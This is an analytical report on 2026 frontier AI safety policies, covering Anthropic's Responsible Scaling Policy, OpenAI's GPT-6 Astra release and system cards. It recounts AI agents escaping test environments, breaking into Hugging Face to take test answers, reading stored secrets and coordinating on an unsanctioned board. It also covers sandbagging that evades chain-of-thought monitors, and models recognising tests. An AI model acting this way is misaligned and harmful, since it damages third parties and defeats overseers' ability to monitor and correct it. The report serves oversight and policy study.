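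By early 2026, Anthropic's models were close to another threshold. On 10 February, the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for AI research, but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it wanted. If the model had crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a written case that it had mitigated the risks of misaligned models. The higher threshold was a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, and version 2.2 of the policy called for at least ASL-4 security, a standard meant to stop theft by state-level attackers, if a model reached it. Anthropic replaced the whole system two weeks after the Opus 4.6 determination.

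### Company plans and industry recommendations

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The main change was a table that lists mitigations in two columns, which remains in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026). One column contains Anthropic's own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever other companies do. The other contains "ambitious industry-wide recommendations" for what every frontier developer should do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic uses the recommendations to guide its planning and lobbying but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

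The gap between what Anthropic plans to do and what it recommends for the industry varies with the danger. Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations continuously for help with known chemical and biological weapons and for misaligned models in high-stakes settings. For novel weapons with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19, it plans protections "at least as strong" as ASL-3 across more types of request. It recommends a stricter standard for the industry, under which even well-resourced groups would be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or misuse stolen weights. This would probably require security at roughly level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Anthropic does not say it expects to meet that standard.

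The gap between what Anthropic recommends for developers and what it plans to do itself is widest for automated research. It recommends that a developer be able to show that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive, could not get significant help in causing a catastrophe. Its own plans are to log and analyse all critical AI development work, run ambitious security research projects, test its models' alignment systematically, and find jailbreaks better than its outside bounty hunters do. These are substantial projects, and an outsider could ask about each of them, but none has to be complete before a model is released.

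Version 3.0 also introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls the goals "not hard commitments" and promises to grade its own progress on them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists a typical goal, set on 19 February 2026, to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that at least matches the combined work of its bounty participants. The goal had a target date of 1 January 2027 and a stated confidence level of "moderate", and Anthropic recorded it as complete in October. The company may change its goals, but it promises to "strive to avoid" making them easier simply because it cannot reach them.

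### Reports on a separate calendar

A Risk Report sets out how dangerous Anthropic thinks its models are and whether their benefits justify the danger. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, rather than with each new release as it does with system cards. The reports cover every publicly deployed model, as well as internal models that pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than earlier ones. Each report describes the situation on a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August could not cover Claude Mythos 5.2 because that model's system card dates from November.

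A separate rule partly fills this gap. When Anthropic publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public, it must publish a risk analysis of that model. A system card can serve this purpose. For an internal model, Anthropic has 30 days to publish the analysis after concluding that the model poses significantly greater risks. The rule doesn't require the analysis to reach a particular conclusion.

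In its policy, Anthropic promises to say when it thinks a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the danger from other companies' systems. It may still go ahead if it explains why the benefits justify the risk. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. If a comparison with competitors plays a major part in the decision, the report also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps choose the board. This is a stronger internal check than OpenAI applies when it takes its rivals' safeguards into account.

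### The two tests applied to version 3.4

| Promise | Would release have waited? | Does it limit users? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain ASL-3 protections | Implied, with no stated consequence | Yes | Standing safeguard |
| Follow described practices or report changes | No | No | Neither |
| Roadmap goals | No | No | Neither |
| Regular Risk Reports | No | No | Neither |
| Risk analysis of a much more capable public model | Arguably, for the document | No | Duty to publish |
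| Delay when far ahead of rivals | Yes | No | Conditional release condition |
| Delay to match careful rivals | Yes | No | Conditional release condition |
| Match a rival's better safeguard | "Not necessarily" | Depends on the safeguard | Neither |

The duty to maintain ASL-3 is the firmest promise about a particular safeguard. Anthropic promises to keep classifiers "at least as robust" as its first Constitutional Classifiers, to maintain access controls for trusted users who are exempt from them, and to continue testing for jailbreaks. It may change the details if the result is equally or more robust. This guards against a company loosening a safeguard after launch better than anything in the OpenAI or Google DeepMind frameworks, because it sets a minimum strength and ties it to a known system.

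However, the minimum dates from May 2025, when the first Constitutional Classifiers protected Claude Opus 4, and a classifier that was adequate for that model may be inadequate for a much more capable successor. In a footnote, Anthropic also describes its column of plans as a summary of commitments made elsewhere, with no "separate or additional plans", but the later sections of the policy contain no separate duty to keep ASL-3 in place. On a strict reading, the promise might therefore be no stronger than the general rule about practices that Anthropic describes in its Risk Reports.

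Under that general rule, when Anthropic describes a mitigation in a Risk Report as in place or coming shortly, it must either keep to the description "or track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", usually in the next report. It "should make a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. If Anthropic weakened a filter and reported it five months later, it would probably have kept this promise. The rule has some value because it obliges Anthropic to publish changes that other developers could make without disclosing them, but users may rely on an outdated description until it does.

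### When Anthropic would still delay

The remaining promises to delay are in Appendix A, and they apply only to "highly capable" models. Anthropic defines these as models it concludes have crossed its threshold for automated AI research. The appendix describes three scenarios.

In the scenario *Anthropic in the lead*, the company has such a model, or will very soon, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In *Competitors have strong safety measures*, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at this level can make such an argument. It will delay as needed to reduce overall risk at least as much as they do. *General upleveling* applies when one competitor adopts a significantly better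 safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to do the same, but will not necessarily delay anything.

Neither promise to delay covers a close race with a careless rival, because Anthropic would not be clearly ahead and its rivals would not all be demonstrably safe. The omission is deliberate, since Anthropic thinks pausing alone in such a race would do harm. But this is also the most likely situation. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, Axios, 30 November 2026) quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as writing that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others had escaped their testing environments during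 the summer, which makes it hard to argue that every competitor had contained the risk.

Since the February rewrite, uncertainty about competitors favours release rather than waiting. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to provide the safeguards unless it could point to a reckless competitor. Now it may proceed unless it has strong evidence about its competitors, and it admits in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies.

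### The threshold Anthropic has reached

The appendix began to apply in practice in November 2026. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research met if models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly helped to double the rate of progress. The doubling refers to the overall rate of progress, not researchers' productivity. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally tripled in a year, the usual combined gain would be ninefold, and a doubled rate would mean a gain of about 81-fold. In July, Anthropic added that the threshold would not be met if AI sped up research dramatically but other factors slowed it by as much.

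Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared two Anthropic documents. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In a filing with the US securities regulator on 10 November, it wrote that it had determined the threshold was met, based on the future models it expects and its overall rate of progress. Zinner notes that both statements can be true. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, had earlier interpreted the policy's threshold as already crossed, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had found this plausible even for July's models.

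Under version 2.2, a model that could accelerate progress this much would have needed at least ASL-4 security. Under version 3.4, the determination triggers Anthropic's planned mitigations for automated research. If Anthropic concludes that a particular model has crossed the threshold, it must also obtain an external review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers the model. It must delay only if one of the two scenarios about competitors applies. The *Anthropic in the lead* scenario includes models that Anthropic will "imminently develop", so a determination about future models may satisfy one of its two conditions. The other, clear evidence that no rival is close, looks hard to meet given what Amodei wrote about the narrow gap between companies.

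### Is a promise to pause alone worth keeping?

Anthropic's main argument for the change is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do, so if the most careful company pauses, the least careful ones may set the pace. The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models and to influence policy. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic repeated the argument in June, writing that a pause by one laboratory would change who leads the field without creating the wider deliberation it wants. A credible slowdown would need several leading companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check on one another, which is difficult because "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos".

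This is a serious argument, and the old footnote shows that Anthropic had already accepted part of it. But it supports an exception for reckless rivals more clearly than it supports dropping the rule. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", and OpenAI has an exception for rivals' releases that leaves its general requirement in place. Anthropic could reply that in a close race such an exception would soon leave little of the rule in force, and that not making a promise is more honest than making one it expects to break.

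In 2024, before he joined Anthropic, Holden Karnofsky argued that the cost of a delayed release gives companies a reason to build safeguards early. Anthropic regards this "forcing function" as a success of its earlier policies and designed the roadmap to preserve it. Public goals with dates can focus a company's work, and they can cover long-term research that no single release would have to wait for. But the penalty for missing them is much lighter. A company that misses a roadmap goal has to admit it, while one that missed a Required Safeguard would have lost revenue until it caught up, and Karnofsky's argument depended on that loss.

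Like OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic argues against fixing safeguards in advance. It found detailed lists "overly rigid" and now prefers to ask what kind of argument a developer should be able to make that its systems are safe. The rigidity of lists is a good reason to replace them with arguments, but it does not explain why release should no longer depend on the argument succeeding, as it still does at Google DeepMind.

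### The critics and Amodei's answer

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that days before Anthropic's stock market debut in November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a statement declaring that the company was not a safe AI lab. Several prominent safety researchers had also broken with Anthropic in the preceding months. Some of them argued that it had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, in which companies use AI models to build more capable successors. On the day of the debut, more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters called for a ban on the practice. That demand goes beyond undoing version 3, because the old policy would also have let Anthropic automate its research once the Required Safeguards were in place.

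Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, objects more specifically to Anthropic's justification for staying at the frontier. Amodei calls it a race to the top, in which responsible practices attract employees and customers and so push competitors to copy them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz replies that racing for the lead also makes others race, which is not worth it if Anthropic's own standards are "woefully inadequate". He adds that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei (2026) concedes in a footnote to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the effect is weaker for a company that is not in front but does not disappear. If Anthropic would keep some of its influence after losing the lead, pausing alone would do the world less harm than the collective-action argument suggests.

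Amodei's broader answer is that Anthropic's conduct matters more than a formal promise. He writes that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, and that it would stop building AI if it no longer believed it could do so safely. Mowshowitz partly accepts this in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). He credits the company with bold stands, some at substantial cost, but finds other decisions "deeply disappointing". He also fairly points out that a company can be the best available and still not be good enough, an objection that a list of good decisions doesn't answer.

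### Delays that the policy did not require

Amodei's essay of 30 November gives the best evidence for his side. He disclosed three separate delays, which news reports sometimes ran together:

- Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, because they were "not yet at the standard" that it thought more capable models required.
- It limited its own staff's use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
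- It postponed the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks.

Johnson applied the six-week figure to the public release, but Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, and Lotz apply it to training. Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the training delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. The company is also moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work, according to Nolan. Smaller research projects continued during the pause and would recover some of the lost time, according to a footnote by Amodei mentioned in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), which quotes a TechCrunch report.

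The pause for the classifiers is the clearest case so far of a release waiting for a particular safeguard. OpenAI's delay in July 2025 was for more testing, and the ASL-3 protections of May 2025 were ready on time. Version 3.4 did not require this pause, because it requires only that classifiers be at least as strong as the 2025 system, and Anthropic was apparently holding itself to a higher standard. The appendix allows for such decisions, since Anthropic writes there that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases it does not list.

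Anthropic's defenders can say that the company held models back without a rule requiring it to. The delays also weaken its claim that pausing unilaterally is self-defeating, at least for pauses of a few weeks. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in this race, and Anthropic accepted the delay with no assurance that its rivals would do the same. Its shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement, though one morning's trading is little evidence of what a longer pause would cost. A voluntary pause is difficult for outsiders to rely on because the company can end it whenever it likes. In the passage about the classifiers, Amodei doesn't name the models or the measure Anthropic will use to judge whether the classifiers are good enough.

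Amodei now wants lawmakers to impose something close to the rule Anthropic dropped. His proposals include "blocking the training or deployment" of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. A law would bind his competitors too, which would remove the collective-action problem. He also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment.

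## What did OpenAI require before it released GPT-6 Astra?

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI required safeguards to stop malicious users from attacking well-defended computer systems with the model, and to catch the model if it attacked such systems without being asked. OpenAI had promised long before to require protections for a model this capable, but it chose most of the specific measures in the seven weeks before launch, after its own models had broken into another company's systems.

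OpenAI was applying the written requirement in its Preparedness Framework for models at the Critical level, whereas Anthropic delayed its models in November though no rule required it to.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16–21 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in; OpenAI traces it to its own models and says so |
| After the incident | OpenAI pauses some frontier training for two weeks |
| 7 August | OpenAI cannot rule out that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity |
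| 18 August | OpenAI announces a rewrite of its framework |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its large training run |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra |
| 20 September–1 October | OpenAI pauses training again after another escape |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, where models try to turn known software flaws into working attacks. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, and the other was a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse and left off the classifiers that protect its products. OpenAI (2026) reported that the models found a previously unknown flaw in software connected to the test environment and used it to reach the internet. They inferred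 that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, broke in, and took them from its production database.

METR found that roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

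OpenAI took several days to realise that its models were responsible for the attack. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI identified the breach of its own test environment on 19 July. OpenAI connected the two on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face already had. The same day, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes how the company had earlier paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks because the model failed in ways that the pre-deployment tests had missed.

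Astra was not involved in the break-in, but the incident exposed weaknesses in how OpenAI trained and tested all its frontier models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the incident that its product safeguards "would have detected" the activity as unsafe. Days later, it made a stronger claim in *Path to Astra*, writing that it believed the safeguards would have prevented the incident. OpenAI had switched these safeguards off for the test, so the incident is stronger evidence about where OpenAI applied its safeguards than about how well they work.

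### What each pause covered

OpenAI paused several kinds of work in 2026, but only some of these pauses could have delayed Astra. Most of the details come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026).

- *Research with tools, from July.* Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided case by case which runs could safely resume.
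- *Two weeks of training.* OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, including some training for Astra. It linked this pause to the Hugging Face incident and gave no exact dates.
- *Astra work below the new security standard, from 7 August.* A "significant number" of these workloads were still on hold on 18 August.
- *The largest planned run, until 28 August.* OpenAI held this run back while it set stricter requirements for the training environment.
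- *The most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October.* This pause came after Astra's release.

The restart on 28 August came four days before OpenAI declared Astra ready, but *Path to Astra* describes the larger runs that OpenAI held back as training for future versions of the model. The restart is evidence that OpenAI applied conditions to training, but it doesn't show that OpenAI held back the version it released in September.

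### From suspicion to release

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from several days of tests and expert assessments that Astra might have Critical cyber abilities. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company was introducing stricter security controls, pausing Astra work that did not meet them, and monitoring all uses of Astra as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that OpenAI would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release.

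Eleven days later, OpenAI said it would revise the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the framework dated mostly from 2023 and covered thresholds that models were now reaching. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". A few days earlier, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest report.

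By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to rate Astra Critical. Without expert guidance, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack on the official stable release. It needed 29 hours for a version that lacked some protections and another 12 for the official one. The outside evidence was less clear-cut. Irregular, a security lab, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI took the cautious option and applied the Critical rating anyway.

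### The safeguards, sorted by the two tests

OpenAI described Astra's safeguards in *Path to Astra* on 1 September, and in its *Safety overview* (2026) and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September. The table applies the two tests to each safeguard.

| Safeguard | Would release have waited? | Limits users? | Type | OpenAI's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse harmful cyber requests | Yes | Yes | Standing safeguard | Required |
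| Classifiers against misuse | Yes | Yes | Standing safeguard | Required; extended from GPT-5.6 |
| Stricter refusals for high-risk accounts | Unclear | Yes | Use restriction, perhaps also a release condition | Among the protections for release |
| Training the model to stay within its authority | Yes | No | Release condition | Required |
| Monitoring of customers' tool use | Probably | Yes, it can stop tasks | Standing safeguard | An "additional layer" |
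| Isolation and monitoring of internal work | Internal work did | No | Condition on internal deployment | Required during development |
| Encryption of checkpoints (saved copies of the model) | Internal work did | No | Condition on internal deployment | Part of the internal safeguards |
| Alignment check before staff use | Staff access did | No | Condition on internal deployment | "Blocking" |
| Limited first period of staff use | Wider staff access did | Staff only | Internal use restriction | Part of the internal safeguards |
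| Limits on advanced cyber work | Probably | Yes | Use restriction that release relied on | To widen after launch |
| Account restrictions and bans | No sign of it | Yes | Use restriction | Existing enforcement |

OpenAI used the word "required" for results more than for particular tools. Under the heading "Safeguards required for critical capabilities", it wrote that its safeguards must robustly prevent malicious use and rapidly detect and contain harmful actions by the model. It then described what it had built to meet those requirements. It never said it would have delayed release for a specific classifier if other protections had been strong enough. Each "yes" in the table therefore means that release depended on some effective protection of that kind.

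Monitoring of customers' tool use was probably necessary for release, although OpenAI regards the model's own alignment as the main protection and writes that it "additionally added" the monitoring. The requirement to detect and contain harmful actions covers customers' use as well as internal work, and only the monitoring system does this directly for customers.

The safety overview also lists better resistance to prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in web pages or documents) and more consistent protections for users under 18. OpenAI did not link either measure to the Critical rating.

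The limits on advanced cyber work greatly reduce what the public can do with Astra. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to create a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that a security flaw can be exploited. It completed 92% under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders. Opening that programme to more people would therefore give them much of the ability that OpenAI withheld at launch.

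### How much the refusal score proves

OpenAI's most prominent figure for misuse is that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison somewhat favors Astra because OpenAI had used attacker models to write prompts that would defeat its earlier models, so it expected those models to score badly. To check whether Astra had merely learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker that it had not used in training. It also tested Astra without the production classifiers, which would probably stop some of the remaining attacks.

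The improvement is probably real, but about one attack in twelve still succeeded against the model alone. OpenAI had published no score that Astra needed to reach, so an outsider cannot say whether 91.5% met the requirement. OpenAI could have judged the whole set of safeguards sufficient even if the result had been 85%.

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, tested Astra on BioTIER with its safeguards in place. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. As a rough comparison, if Meta scores the test the same way, Astra would narrowly clear Meta's illustrative pass mark of 80% and GPT-5.6 Sol would fail.

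Other tests support OpenAI's decision better. Four private organisations tried to break the safeguards with more access than ordinary users have, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. The company added protections against them and wrote that it was still testing those protections. One measured part of this work used about 200,000 GPU-hours.

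### Better behaviour, weaker monitoring

OpenAI's monitoring system reads a model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. The system can pause or end a task if it detects a serious problem. Fortune (2026) reported an internal rule that staff must pause a training run or evaluation if they cannot dismiss an alert within 30 minutes. In some uses, the customer version can raise an alert but cannot stop the task. Because it runs alongside the model, harm can also occur before it intervenes.

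Astra is also harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI told both models to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor that read only their reasoning caught almost every case with Sol and fewer than 11% with Astra. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch a model that did this covertly. This matters because OpenAI relies on capability tests to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Astra did not hide its abilities in this way unless OpenAI told it to.

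OpenAI released the model anyway, mainly because Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol in its alignment tests. In simulated coding work for OpenAI staff, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test modelled on the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked surrounding systems in more than half of cases, while Astra never did.

The outside testers' findings were less reassuring. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra difficult hacking tasks in a simulation where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects or took similar malicious actions in 60 of 499 runs, but in only 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly. Astra often suspected that it was in a simulation, so the result may overstate what it would do outside one. Apollo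 Research, a safety lab, had three days with the model and found that it often recognised tests. Apollo therefore did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence in either direction.

OpenAI had required both a very high standard of alignment and an effective second line of defence, but it accepted weaker monitoring because the alignment results were strong. This choice is defensible, because a model that rarely misbehaves gives monitors less to catch. However, OpenAI's judgements of both alignment and monitoring depend on tests that Astra often recognises. OpenAI now says it will not accept further losses in monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to demonstrate alignment. That could become a release condition for a later model, but OpenAI has not published the limit.

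### Did the release wait?

Astra's release probably waited for safeguards. OpenAI announced the slowdown on 7 August, before anyone could know how it would end, and the slowdown put costly research on hold for weeks. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the release had been "delayed a certain number of weeks because everything was paused after Hugging Face". The company then took extra time to make sure Astra was safe.

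The length and causes of the delay are less certain. OpenAI had not published a launch date, so outsiders can't measure the delay. The spokesperson gave two causes, the first of which was a general freeze after an incident that did not involve Astra. OpenAI never identified the last safeguard it had to finish. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported on 10 August that the company would eventually release the model. This is consistent with the claim that OpenAI required safeguards before release, since a release condition can delay a launch without cancelling it.

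The framework's threshold, general safeguards requirement and approval procedure were in place before Astra. As far as the public record shows, OpenAI followed that procedure, from the internal Safeguards Report to the leadership's decision.

OpenAI decided what those safeguards would be after the July incident, when it set new requirements for isolation, extended its monitoring, introduced the alignment check before staff use and built the test modelled on the break-in. It could hardly have designed that last test sooner. But it also decided during those weeks what counted as sufficient, so it could have adjusted the standard to fit whatever it had managed to build. It also judged Astra under a framework that it had said, 16 days before launch, needed to be broader.

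The order of announcements matters too, because the framework's duty to halt development applied only to a model that had reached Critical. From 7 August, OpenAI wrote only that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it continued some smaller-scale work under stricter controls. On 1 September, it announced in the same post that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI therefore never publicly called Astra Critical without also calling it adequately protected, and the duty to halt never clearly applied. In OpenAI's defence, it tightened its controls on a suspicion, and waiting for certainty would have left Astra with weaker protection for longer.

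Some safeguards required during development were not in place when Astra reached the threshold. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote that it was still implementing the stricter controls, and on 18 August that it had "started implementing" stronger requirements for frontier research. Before the July incident, its monitoring had not covered every training run that used tools. It began to require monitoring whenever Astra used tools only after 7 August. Astra must have had its abilities before OpenAI measured them, so for at least a short time the company was developing a possibly Critical model without protections that it soon made mandatory. OpenAI was right to pause the work that fell short, but the pause could not protect work done before it.

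### What changed after launch

OpenAI said it expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it "ultimately" intended, and that it planned to reduce unnecessary interruptions and admit more people to Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features at first. According to Fortune, OpenAI would widen access once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration". OpenAI gave no number or date for this and declined to name the first organisations.

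No dated public record shows OpenAI loosening any of these measures. On release day, OpenAI said that organisations and individuals could apply for trusted access, with availability "expanding in phases", but it gave no schedule. The system card's change log, which runs to 29 September, lists corrections, clarifications and new appendices, but no weakening of a safeguard. OpenAI could have admitted more customers or adjusted a filter without editing the card, so the log cannot rule out a change.

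OpenAI updated the card on 29 September with an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. On 5 November it announced GPT-6 Cyber, which it lists in its *Safety* news as a separate product. Neither announcement by itself shows that OpenAI relaxed the limits it set for Astra in September.

The best-documented change after launch was stricter rules for training. Less than three weeks after OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient, the company's AI agents escaped a test environment again. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the improvements OpenAI had made after July "proved insufficient". OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, and now runs frontier training without live internet access.

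In *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, OpenAI pointed out that its research settings differ from the settings in which customers use its models. The second escape is therefore weak evidence about the safety of the released Astra, but stronger evidence against the internal protections, because isolation was among the safeguards OpenAI had cited when it declared the model ready.

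## Do system cards show which safeguards release depended on?

Recent system cards only partly show which safeguards release depended on. They describe the safeguards on a model, and Anthropic has publicly tied the general release of its strongest model to two groups of safeguards. It is harder to learn how strong those safeguards had to be, when they took effect, or what would lead the company to change them. Companies have also published some cards weeks after releasing the model.

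A complete system card would show which safeguards release depended on, when each started working, how the company tested them, and who approved the release. It would also show which measures continue after release and what would loosen or tighten them.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic offers its most capable model in two versions, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, which differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026), says that Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, "which allows us to make it available to all users". Organisations that want the model for security work or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which is more permissive in those fields.

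This wording implies that Anthropic would not have offered the model to everyone without the safeguards, and its earlier decisions that year support that reading. In April, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview "generally available," citing the model's large increase in capabilities, and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. In June, it released Fable 5 to the public with additional safeguards. Outsiders can rarely compare a company's decisions with and without a safeguard. This comparison is inexact because the models were different, but it is better evidence of a release condition than the wording alone.

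The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the safeguards broadly, as measures that prevent Fable from "performing certain tasks in high-risk, dual-use domains", meaning fields where the same knowledge can help or harm. It identifies which fields mattered, but not which classifier had to be ready before release or how many attacks it had to withstand.

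### The six questions put to Claude Sonnet 5.5

Anthropic (2026) publishes summaries of its system cards in its Transparency Hub. The summary for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper model released in September, contains these answers.

| Question | Answer in the summary | Deciding words |
|---|---|---|
| Which safeguards did release depend on? | Filters against help with chemical and biological weapons | "safeguards to match" |
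| When did each start working? | No date, only the month of release | "September 2026" |
| How did Anthropic test them? | Many tests of the model, no score for the filters | "the same automated filters we used for Claude Opus 5" |
| Who approved release? | Nobody by name or office | "we deployed" |
| Which measures continue? | No separate list | "We describe our safeguards further in our most recent Risk Report" |
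| What would loosen or tighten them? | A reason for the present level, no rule for later changes | "rather than the broader safeguards we use for Claude Opus 5.5" |

The full card is much longer than the summary, so an answer missing from the summary may be in the card. Anthropic's general policy names the usual decision-makers but doesn't record who approved a particular model.

The last row of the table shows that models with the same status under Anthropic's formal thresholds can have different safeguards. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and the small model Haiku 5.5 as able to help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, and none has reached the higher threshold for novel ones. Opus 5.5 has broader safeguards, which also restrict some biology research that could do good as well as harm. Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have the narrower set from Opus 5, because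 Anthropic judges them well below Opus 5.5 at developing new weapons.

Anthropic strengthened the safeguards on Opus 5.5 before the model reached the next threshold, which is a sensible way to match protection to danger. But it means nobody can tell which safeguards a model has from the threshold it has reached. If Opus 5.5 couldn't be released without the broader set of safeguards, the trigger was a level of ability between the two thresholds, and Anthropic doesn't define that level in the summary.

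Readers need several documents to follow the reasoning. To find out which safeguards apply to Sonnet 5.5, they have to look up Opus 5 and the Risk Report. Part of the evidence that Sonnet 5.5 falls short of the higher thresholds is about Opus 5.5. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic similarly describes that model as no more capable overall than Fable 5. Such comparisons avoid repeating expensive tests on weaker models, but an error in assessing one model can carry over to the next.

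*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an essay on eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, proposes a useful standard for such documents. An outsider should be able to trace the reasoning from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the mitigations, and then to the remaining risk. A document missing one of these links can still be candid and detailed, but the public has to accept the company's judgement without seeing how the company reached it. By this standard, the Sonnet 5.5 summary is strong on measured behaviour but weak at connecting the filters to the remaining risk.

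### Tests of the model and tests of its safeguards

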